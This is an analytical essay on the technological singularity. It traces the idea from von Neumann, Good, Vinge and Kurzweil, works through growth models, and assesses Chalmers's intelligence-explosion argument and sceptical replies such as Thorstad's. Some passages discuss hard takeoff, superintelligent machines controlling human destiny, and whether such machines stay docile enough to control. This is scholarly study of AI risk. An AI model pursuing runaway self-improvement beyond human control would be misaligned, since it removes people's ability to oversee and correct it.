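# Conceptual problems of the technological singularity and their relevance to technology forecasting

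## What "technological singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes explosive, abrupt or impossible to foresee. In the best-known versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes this change by surpassing the most capable humans and carrying out research at machine speed rather than human speed. Other versions don't involve AI and are based on a long acceleration in technology or the world economy. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. Physicists borrowed it to describe the centre of a black hole.

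The "or" in that definition covers a good deal of disagreement, since a change can be explosive without being abrupt, and abrupt without being hard to foresee. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings in the literature and notes that some critics would rather drop the term altogether. That seems too drastic, because most of the meanings go back to a handful of people whose claims are clear enough to argue about.

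### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" seems to have entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave the idea one sentence and did not mention machine intelligence, propose a mechanism or give a date. The words are his paraphrase, although later writers quote them as von Neumann's own. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

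We don't know what von Neumann had in mind, but he did publish a related idea. His 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, describes an industrial revolution that keeps accelerating until it runs out of geographical and political room on a finite globe. This exhausts a margin of safety, but technical progress itself meets no limit.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument premise by premise. According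 to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good had already described the idea in 1959, and Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was hopeful about it, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. In his best-known line, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Kurzweil both end the quotation before that condition.

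Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady improvement. Beyond the singularity, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

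That is a claim about foresight, but in the same essay Vinge also describes accelerating progress, a runaway in Good's sense, and change that might come "in the blink of an eye". He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman intellect, in Vinge's view, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

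The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned the emphasis to acceleration. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, while people merge with their technology. He held that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives this figure. A smoothly doubling rate gives closer to 15,000 years, which still supports his argument.

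Kurzweil dated the singularity to around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported when his book *The Singularity Is Near* came out. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of his reasoning, points out that the events he expected in the early 2030s should already be profoundly disruptive, so it is unclear what separate event the 2045 date refers to.

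### Four claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was annoyed to see all this "mashed up into Singularity paste". His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) sorts the writers into three groups and attributes to each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

The accelerating-change school's core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that let us predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion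 school's core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, since the improved minds can work on the next improvement. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a critical mass of uranium, and that this process leads to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans) before it reaches physical limits.

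Yudkowsky's best observation is that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any such forecast. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would by then be far above the old curve. A writer who argues for the core claims and then draws conclusions from the strong ones is therefore relying on premises that cannot all be true.

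Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings, though he agreed that the major groupings are the same three as Yudkowsky's. Neither scheme has a separate category for a discontinuity, which is a jump well above the previous trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by two points a year and then rises by twenty in a single year, it has made ten years of progress in one. Yudkowsky's scheme includes such jumps only implicitly, within the strong intelligence explosion. Sandberg's closest meaning is the phase transition to a new form of organisation, and he treats speed separately because almost any kind of singularity might be fast or slow. Discontinuity needs its own category because people who have to react to a change may care more about how abrupt it is than about how far it finally goes.

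| Claim | What it amounts to | Yudkowsky's school | Sandberg's nearest meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology or output grows exponentially or faster | Accelerating change | Accelerating change, self-improving technology, infinite progress |
| Prediction horizon | Beyond some point human forecasts fail | Event horizon | Prediction horizon |
| Intelligence explosion | Each generation of machines designs a better one, in quick succession | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion, emergence of superintelligence |
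| Discontinuity | A jump well above the earlier trend | No school of its own | Phase transition |

The remaining two of the nine are the complexity disaster and the inflexion point. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis changes the dynamics. In the inflexion point version, growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of the word's usual sense. Yudkowsky would not count the inflexion point as a thesis, because it comes with a definition but no argument.

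### How the claims come apart

Kurzweil describes accelerating change without a prediction horizon, at least in practice, since he puts dates on future machines. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, is a clearer example because it involves no computers and nothing smarter than a human being. In the model, output per head stays at subsistence level, so better technology means more people. More people have more ideas, which improve the technology. The growth rate of population therefore rises in proportion to population, and Kremer found that history roughly followed this pattern.

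A prediction horizon can exist without any technological progress. Sandberg describes a market model by Kay Hamacher that involves no invention. In it, each round's price determines the next round's quantity, and that quantity determines the next price. For some shapes of supply and demand the sequence is chaotic, so a tiny error in the current price grows exponentially and makes the forecast useless after enough rounds.

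An intelligence explosion does not require earlier acceleration, and Good's argument does not rely on a trend. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who also call the explosion a "technological singularity", define it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. That could happen after forty years of stagnation as well as after forty years of Moore's law. The explosion also does not have to be a discontinuity. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still be debating afterwards, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The same feedback could drive both. Vinge was hopeful about the soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about the hard one.

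The economist Robin Hanson's reconstruction of world output over two million years is an example of discontinuity without an intelligence explosion. According to Sandberg, it fits three periods of steady exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Growth therefore accelerated in two steps, each of which multiplied the growth rate more than a hundredfold. Neither step involved human brains redesigning themselves. Each shift was rapid only in the sense that it took less than one doubling time of the older economy. For farming, that allows a couple of hundred thousand years, so a change that looks sharp on a graph may have been too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

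Conversely, steady progress can look sudden. Suppose that human scores on some scale run from 100 to 105, and that machines start at zero and gain five points a year. The machines score below everyone for twenty years, then above everyone little more than a year later. To an observer who only compares machines with people, this looks like a sudden jump, even though the machines improved at a constant rate. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover and traces the idea to Yudkowsky.

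### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In ordinary speech "exponential" often just means very fast, but in mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate. This difference determines whether a formula contains a mathematical singularity.

Let x be some index of technology that stands at 1 today and grows by 2 per cent a year:

dx/dt = 0.02x, so x = e^(0.02t)

After 50 years x is about 2.7, and after 100 years about 7.4. Under this formula, x doubles about every 35 years and is finite at every date. The curve also has no special point, because any stretch of an exponential is a vertically rescaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. The "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says a barely noticeable trend turns explosive, therefore moves when the graph's scale changes.

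Now square the x on the right-hand side:

dx/dt = 0.02x²

The percentage growth rate is no longer fixed at 2 per cent. It is 2 per cent times x, and it climbs as x climbs. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from x = 1 gives 1 − 1/x = 0.02t, or

x = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

This is hyperbolic growth. At t = 50 the denominator is zero, and x is infinite.

| Year | Exponential x | Hyperbolic x | Growth rate of the hyperbolic x |
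|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2% a year |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

This is because the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12½, the one after that 6¼, and the whole infinite series adds up to 50 years. The early rows are a problem for forecasters because the two formulas differ by only about 2 per cent after ten years, and noise in any real series would hide that difference.

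Both are cases of dx/dt = g·x^φ, where φ (phi) measures how strongly growth depends on what has already accumulated. Growth is exponential when φ is 1, but x reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is even slightly above 1. Sandberg's most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is right about the shape of the curve, but the date depends heavily on how far φ is above 1. Starting from x = 1 with g = 0.02, x reaches infinity after 1/(0.02(φ − 1)) years, which is 50 years if φ is 2, 500 if it is 1.1 and 5,000 if it is 1.01.

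Two mild assumptions can together produce the same effect as a high exponent built directly into the model. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff assumed that a constant flow of money is spent on machine researchers, and that computing power per dollar doubles faster the more researchers there are, human or machine. In Sandberg's version of this model, with a starting doubling time of four years, the research community becomes infinite in under five years at one level of spending, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth of that level.

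Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, lies between the two kinds of growth. It is extremely fast but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil chose it deliberately. He said in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, that a power greater than 1 was difficult to justify on theoretical grounds. His singularity is the most famous in the literature, but he states explicitly in his book that growth rates stay finite and that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity.

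### What an infinite value means

The number of researchers, dollars or calculations is always finite, so a formula in which one of them reaches infinity must fail before the date when it does. In the worked example, each doubling takes half of the time that remains before the end of year 50. An hour before the end, x must double in half an hour, and then again in a quarter of an hour. But whatever x stands for, people or machines have to run experiments and build equipment, which takes time. The equation leaves out these delays, which matter little when a doubling takes 25 years but near the end determine how fast x can grow.

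Sandberg draws a comparison with the theory of gravity, where infinities mark the limits of what the theory covers. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a mathematical singularity as a sign that a change of regime is approaching. The formula doesn't determine what the new regime will be. Growth might continue at a high but finite rate, level off, or collapse. Human population followed a hyperbola closely enough that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues used it to publish a doomsday date in 1960, but since about 1970 population has grown more slowly than the curve predicts, and no doomsday has occurred.

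It is just as much a mistake to reject a model because it contains an infinity, which is roughly what the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen did. They argued that φ cannot exceed 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also required that knowledge not begin from nothing at some finite date in the past, which excludes values below 1 and leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that an equation need not be assumed to hold for all time. A hyperbola might describe two centuries well and break down in the third, and one should judge it by its fit to the first two. I find no good answer to this in Hakenes and Irmen's argument as Sandberg reports it.

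That reply seems right, but it also means that a good fit to the past does not make the date at which the model reaches infinity a forecast of any particular event. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, called the usefulness of such dated predictions debatable.

Few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, and Vinge said in 2005 that his own use of the word did not require anything to become infinite. People still disagree about whether any of the four claims is true and, separately, whether any of them would help a planner. A prediction horizon might be real but give a planner nothing to act on. A growth curve that is certain to fail one day might still be the best guide available for the next ten years.

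## The argument that machine intelligence would explode

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines of his paper. Written out in steps, including one that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
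4. Those machines will design better ones in turn, and the gains will stay large enough for long enough to add up.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, few people would dispute step 2, and step 3 follows from both. The argument depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps and which Good supported only with the word "unquestionably".

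Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in part of the missing reasoning. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is better at design than people are, then it can design a machine better than itself, which can do the same in turn. Each machine is better than the last, but a sequence can keep rising and still stay below a fixed limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stays below 2.

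Step 3 has a smaller gap. Good compared his machine with any single human, but building one would probably take a whole laboratory, drawing on the published work of thousands of other people. A machine could outclass each of these people and still be a worse designer than all of them together. The natural reply is that software is easy to copy, so anyone with one such machine could soon have many. That works if there are enough computers to run the copies, but it makes the explosion depend on hardware as well as intelligence.

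### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" in a narrow sense, for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

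1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the two, still roughly within centuries. These ranges are more cautious than the dates that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His caution makes the premises easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. Every premise would be true if AI+ arrived forty years after AI and AI++ forty years after that, but few people living through those years would call the change an explosion.

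The phrase "absent defeaters" also needs care. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, because circumstances get in the way. Others are motivational, because nobody wants to continue or somebody forbids it. Chalmers mentions two of each:

- Disasters (situational): a nuclear war sets technology back too far for the work to continue.
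- Resource limits (situational): the machines run short of energy, as most feedback loops in nature eventually do.
- Disinclination (motivational): an AI+ works out that creating a successor is not in its interests.
- Active prevention (motivational): governments block the research by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely, but he was less sure that prevention could last. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, most of them thought their government would not try it, because a foreign power might then get AI+ first.

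If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly empty, because it would mean only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. Under the narrower definition, a critic who thinks people will never be clever enough to build AI is denying a premise, because this critic thinks the capacity is missing. Chalmers admitted that the distinction is blurry for a shortage of chips or electricity, which might be a defeater or might mean that the capacity never existed. If it is a defeater, he can agree that the shortage will keep superintelligence from ever arriving and still hold that his argument is sound.

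### The support for each premise

Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

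Chalmers measured intelligence through behaviour alone, which let him avoid most of the decades-long philosophical debate about whether a machine could have a mind. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulated brain might have no mind, but a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even without an inner life. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replied that an artificial system could use the same processes. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical drives part of human behaviour. Chalmers saw little evidence for this, but did not think the matter entirely settled.

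Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more interesting objection to the evolutionary argument in a commentary on the article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Intelligence might evolve so rarely that very few planets ever produce it. Anyone able to ask how likely it is to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our own existence tells us little about the odds. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers saw some grounds for resisting this objection, since intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, for example. But he accepted that there was enough doubt to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on the emulation argument.

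The best argument that AI will arrive relies on brain emulation, which makes it harder to support the premise that AI+ will soon follow AI. Chalmers based this premise on the claim that people will produce AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible. Ordinary biological reproduction is not, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because once an emulation is accurate enough, further accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent.

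Chalmers answered that emulated brains, run on fast hardware or in large numbers, could help people find an extendible method, and that researchers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. This is a plausible prediction about how research would go, but someone could accept the emulation argument and still doubt the prediction.

To support the premise that AI++ will follow AI+, Chalmers turned step 4 of Good's argument into a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system is created by the previous one and is more intelligent by at least δ. If there is always a next system, the series will eventually reach AI++. To guarantee a next system, Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the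 ability to design intelligent systems.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers used 100 times human intelligence, on some suitable scale, as an illustrative threshold for superintelligence. Whether machines ever reach that threshold depends on how the gain in intelligence changes from one generation to the next. The table starts from an intelligence of 1.

| Gain at each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
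|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | Passes 100 at generation 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never reaches 1.22 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.56 | Passes 100 after about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations |

The halving gains are Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. In the last row, intelligence eventually passes any level, but reaching 100 would take nearly two trillion years even if each generation took only one second. Gains that shrink at a moderate pace are therefore enough to prevent an explosion, so a critic doesn't have to show that intelligence has an upper limit.

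Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, by which he meant a reason why no capacity would amplify itself. But he suspected that gains would grow rather than shrink. He argued that even among humans, small differences in design ability lead to large differences in results. Turing's ability produced the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that what someone can design is very sensitive to ability, but not that the thing designed is more intelligent than its designer, since Turing's computers certainly weren't more intelligent than he was.

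He also considered the worry that designers who improve a system by small steps might get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. He replied that there are an enormous number of possible paths, and that a designer who sees a promising design some distance away can leap to it. This seems right for designers who can recognise such a design before building it.

The best defence of the thesis is that it only has to hold for one kind of system and for a limited number of generations, such as the 49 in the first row. People would have to be able to build the first system of that kind, and each system would have to be able to build a sufficiently better one. Chalmers pointed out that the series could also start with a program much less intelligent than a human, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors, although he thought it was not obvious that such programs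 exist.

The capacity that amplifies itself could be something other than intelligence. Chalmers restated the argument with a capacity G, such as programming ability, where systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more still. The argument then needs a second capacity, H, that people care about, perhaps some kind of reasoning ability, and that rises when G rises far enough. If G explodes, so does H. This version answers the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence, but it adds another way for the argument to fail, because a machine might become extremely good at programming without becoming any better at making peace. Chalmers called it a substantive open question how strongly such capacities are correlated, and he expected enough correlation to make an explosion interesting.

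### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to make the system more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three speeds of takeoff he distinguished. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

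Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through what the formula implies. Let optimisation power be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is the effort of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and growth becomes linear. For hyperbolic growth, recalcitrance has to fall as intelligence rises. The next table leaves out β and writes g for α/k, where k is now the recalcitrance at I = 1.

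| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | dI/dt | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | g | Linear |
| stays the same | g × I | Exponential |
| halves | g × I² | Hyperbolic |

All three cases have the same formula and the same machine working on itself, so the feedback loop alone doesn't determine whether an explosion occurs.

Benthall provisionally counts the exponential case as an intelligence explosion, which is generous, because money in a savings account also grows exponentially. Whether such growth is dramatic depends on the size of α/k, which the formula gives no way to measure because, as Benthall notes, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. The formula also goes against the usual picture. If outside effort stays constant, the percentage growth rate is (α + β/I)/k, which falls towards α/k as I rises. The machine's progress therefore slows in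 percentage terms even as it does a growing share of the work on itself.

One reason to expect recalcitrance to rise is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Benthall added an argument about prediction, which is part of most intelligent activity. A system can't do better than process its data perfectly, or work faster than its hardware allows, so beyond some point it needs better hardware or better data from the outside world to improve. This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent in isolation by rewriting its own code. It is much weaker against machines that can order chips and run experiments, and Benthall agrees that it isn't decisive.

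Hyperbolic growth also requires each cycle of improvement to be shorter than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, calls the length of a cycle the generation time. It shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time approaches zero, however large the improvement in each generation.

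Chalmers described a scenario that meets this condition by combining the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion". A machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on, which gives an infinite number of generations within four years. He added that the laws of physics would end the process before then.

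A more mundane limit would end it sooner. Suppose each generation takes at least a month, because someone has to make the chips and train the new system. The machines reach this minimum after five generations, in just under four years. From then on, intelligence increases by 10 per cent a month, so it roughly triples each year. This growth is exponential, so there is no longer a mathematical singularity, but anyone worried about the original scenario would be almost as worried about this one.

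### The 2012 symposium

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, including those by Kurzweil and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright. Only three of those seven dealt with his premises in detail.

One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series approaches a limit, as with the halving gains above. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since every system in the series must exceed its creator by at least δ. This is logically correct, but if the gains shrink below δ, the next system in the series doesn't exist, and the premise that there is always a next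 one is false. McDermott's objection therefore still applies to the proportionality thesis. Chalmers conceded that one could question the premise in this way.

McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough, and that later systems would find new methods. He added that even if human intelligence were close to the limit for any algorithm, running many systems at high speed could produce something very close to AI++. He thought a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would surely be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

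This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a limit on intelligence would make the whole subject unimportant. But in the original article Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. His fast being might be as consequential as a superintelligence, and as hard to control, but it would not be an example of what he set out to prove.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice, which presupposes a scale on which differences in intelligence are meaningful. Chalmers noted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limited it to scales that match our intuitions about intelligence.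 A narrower version of Pigliucci's complaint still holds, because the argument's term "proportionate" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the scale.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related concern that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two scales that people care about equally.

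Selmer Bringsjord, another philosopher, used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers can never create machines that compute more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He concluded that AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that if humans compute no more than a Turing machine can, the same is true of mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the upper limit of intelligence for such systems. There may be plenty of room for AI++ without any new kind of computation. Bringsjord's objection therefore fails unless the human mind already goes beyond Turing machines, which Chalmers saw little reason to believe.

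Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is increasing anyway, through culture and a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. He also saw little reason to expect that cultural development would, within centuries, close a gap as wide as that between humans and mice. Still, Hanson's objection arises because the argument allows so much time. If AI++ can take centuries to arrive, it is not obvious that it would be a break from the progress civilisation makes in the meantime.

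Three sceptics argued that human intelligence is more than information processing and depends on understanding (Susan Greenfield), embodiment (Francis Heylighen) or culture (Chris Nunn). Chalmers replied that designers could give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This reply defends the possibility of superintelligence well enough, but bodies and cultures take time to develop. If every generation of machines needed a period of development, there would be a minimum time between generations, and the explosion would be slower.

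The most revealing challenge came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who suggested that the same reasoning applies to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is itself teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, so the reasoning must be flawed, at least when applied to teachers. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain probably limits what any teacher can achieve.

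An AI designer can replace the brain, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing one. This fact about computers removes one limit but doesn't show that there are no others. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument depends largely on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that the growth the argument requires is implausible, and economists have tried to measure the returns to research directly.

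### Possibility, probability and speed

The argument is strongest as a case that an intelligence explosion is possible. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the limits of intelligence. Someone who disagrees has to believe either that the human brain happens to be near the maximum, or that something permanently stops people from building anything better. Both are possible, but there is little evidence for either.

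It is much harder to get a probability from the argument. Chalmers gave his own odds only for human-level AI, and said that considerations internal to AI can't rule out defeaters such as a war or a ban. If each of the three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, and there is an even chance of no defeater, the probability of AI++ is about 26 per cent. With 95 per cent for each premise and 90 per cent for no defeater, it is 77 per cent. Nothing in the argument favours either estimate. Chalmers's practical conclusion requires a much lower probability, since he thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would be a good reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it.

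The argument establishes least about speed, even though an explosion is supposed to be fast. The induction from AI+ to AI++ does not specify a timescale, and Chalmers added "soon after" through a separate premise, that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times human intelligence. If each generation takes a month, this is about four years. If each takes two years, it is 98 years, which is too slow even for "within decades". The gains in intelligence are the same in both cases, which differ only in how long it takes to design, build and test each new machine.

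## The argument that improvement would slow instead

For machine intelligence to explode, the gain at each generation has to stay large for dozens of generations. Most sceptics expect the gains to shrink, but they can still believe that machines will surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth in its intelligence.

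The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case that improvement would slow in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow, so an impressive new AI system doesn't refute him unless it also helps developers build its successors faster.

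### The hypothesis Thorstad rejects

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through self-improvement, that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and that it will end in a "discontinuity". He uses that word to mean a break in human history rather than a jump above a trend. After the break, machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people would control human destiny.

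Intelligence may grow exponentially or hyperbolically, and the speed could vary widely. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

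- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as research goes on.
- One slow component can hold up a whole process.
- Resources are finite, and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

There is no intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if intelligence lags far enough behind computing power. Slow components and physical limits might only restrict how fast an explosion happens or the level of intelligence it reaches. The demand for extraordinary evidence concerns how confident anyone should be beforehand, not what machines will do.

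### Shrinking gains

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

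Whether shrinking gains would keep intelligence below Chalmers's threshold of 100 times its starting value depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent. If each later gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before, intelligence levels off at about 7 times its starting value. If each is only a hundredth smaller, intelligence passes the threshold at generation 65, against generation 49 with steady gains, and levels off at nearly 17,000 times. Thorstad makes it likely that gains would shrink, but we can't tell how fast from the fishing comparison.

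Walsh thought that AI research had shown this pattern, with quick early successes followed by great difficulty, which helps explain why its pioneers were so optimistic. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) observed that his own earlier work contained nearly the same objections as Walsh's, then replied to them point by point. He noted that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. That is true, but this kind of growth is far too slow to be an explosion. Yampolskiy also suggested that a system's discoveries about how to improve might themselves get better. This could offset the decline in gains, but he gave no evidence that it would.

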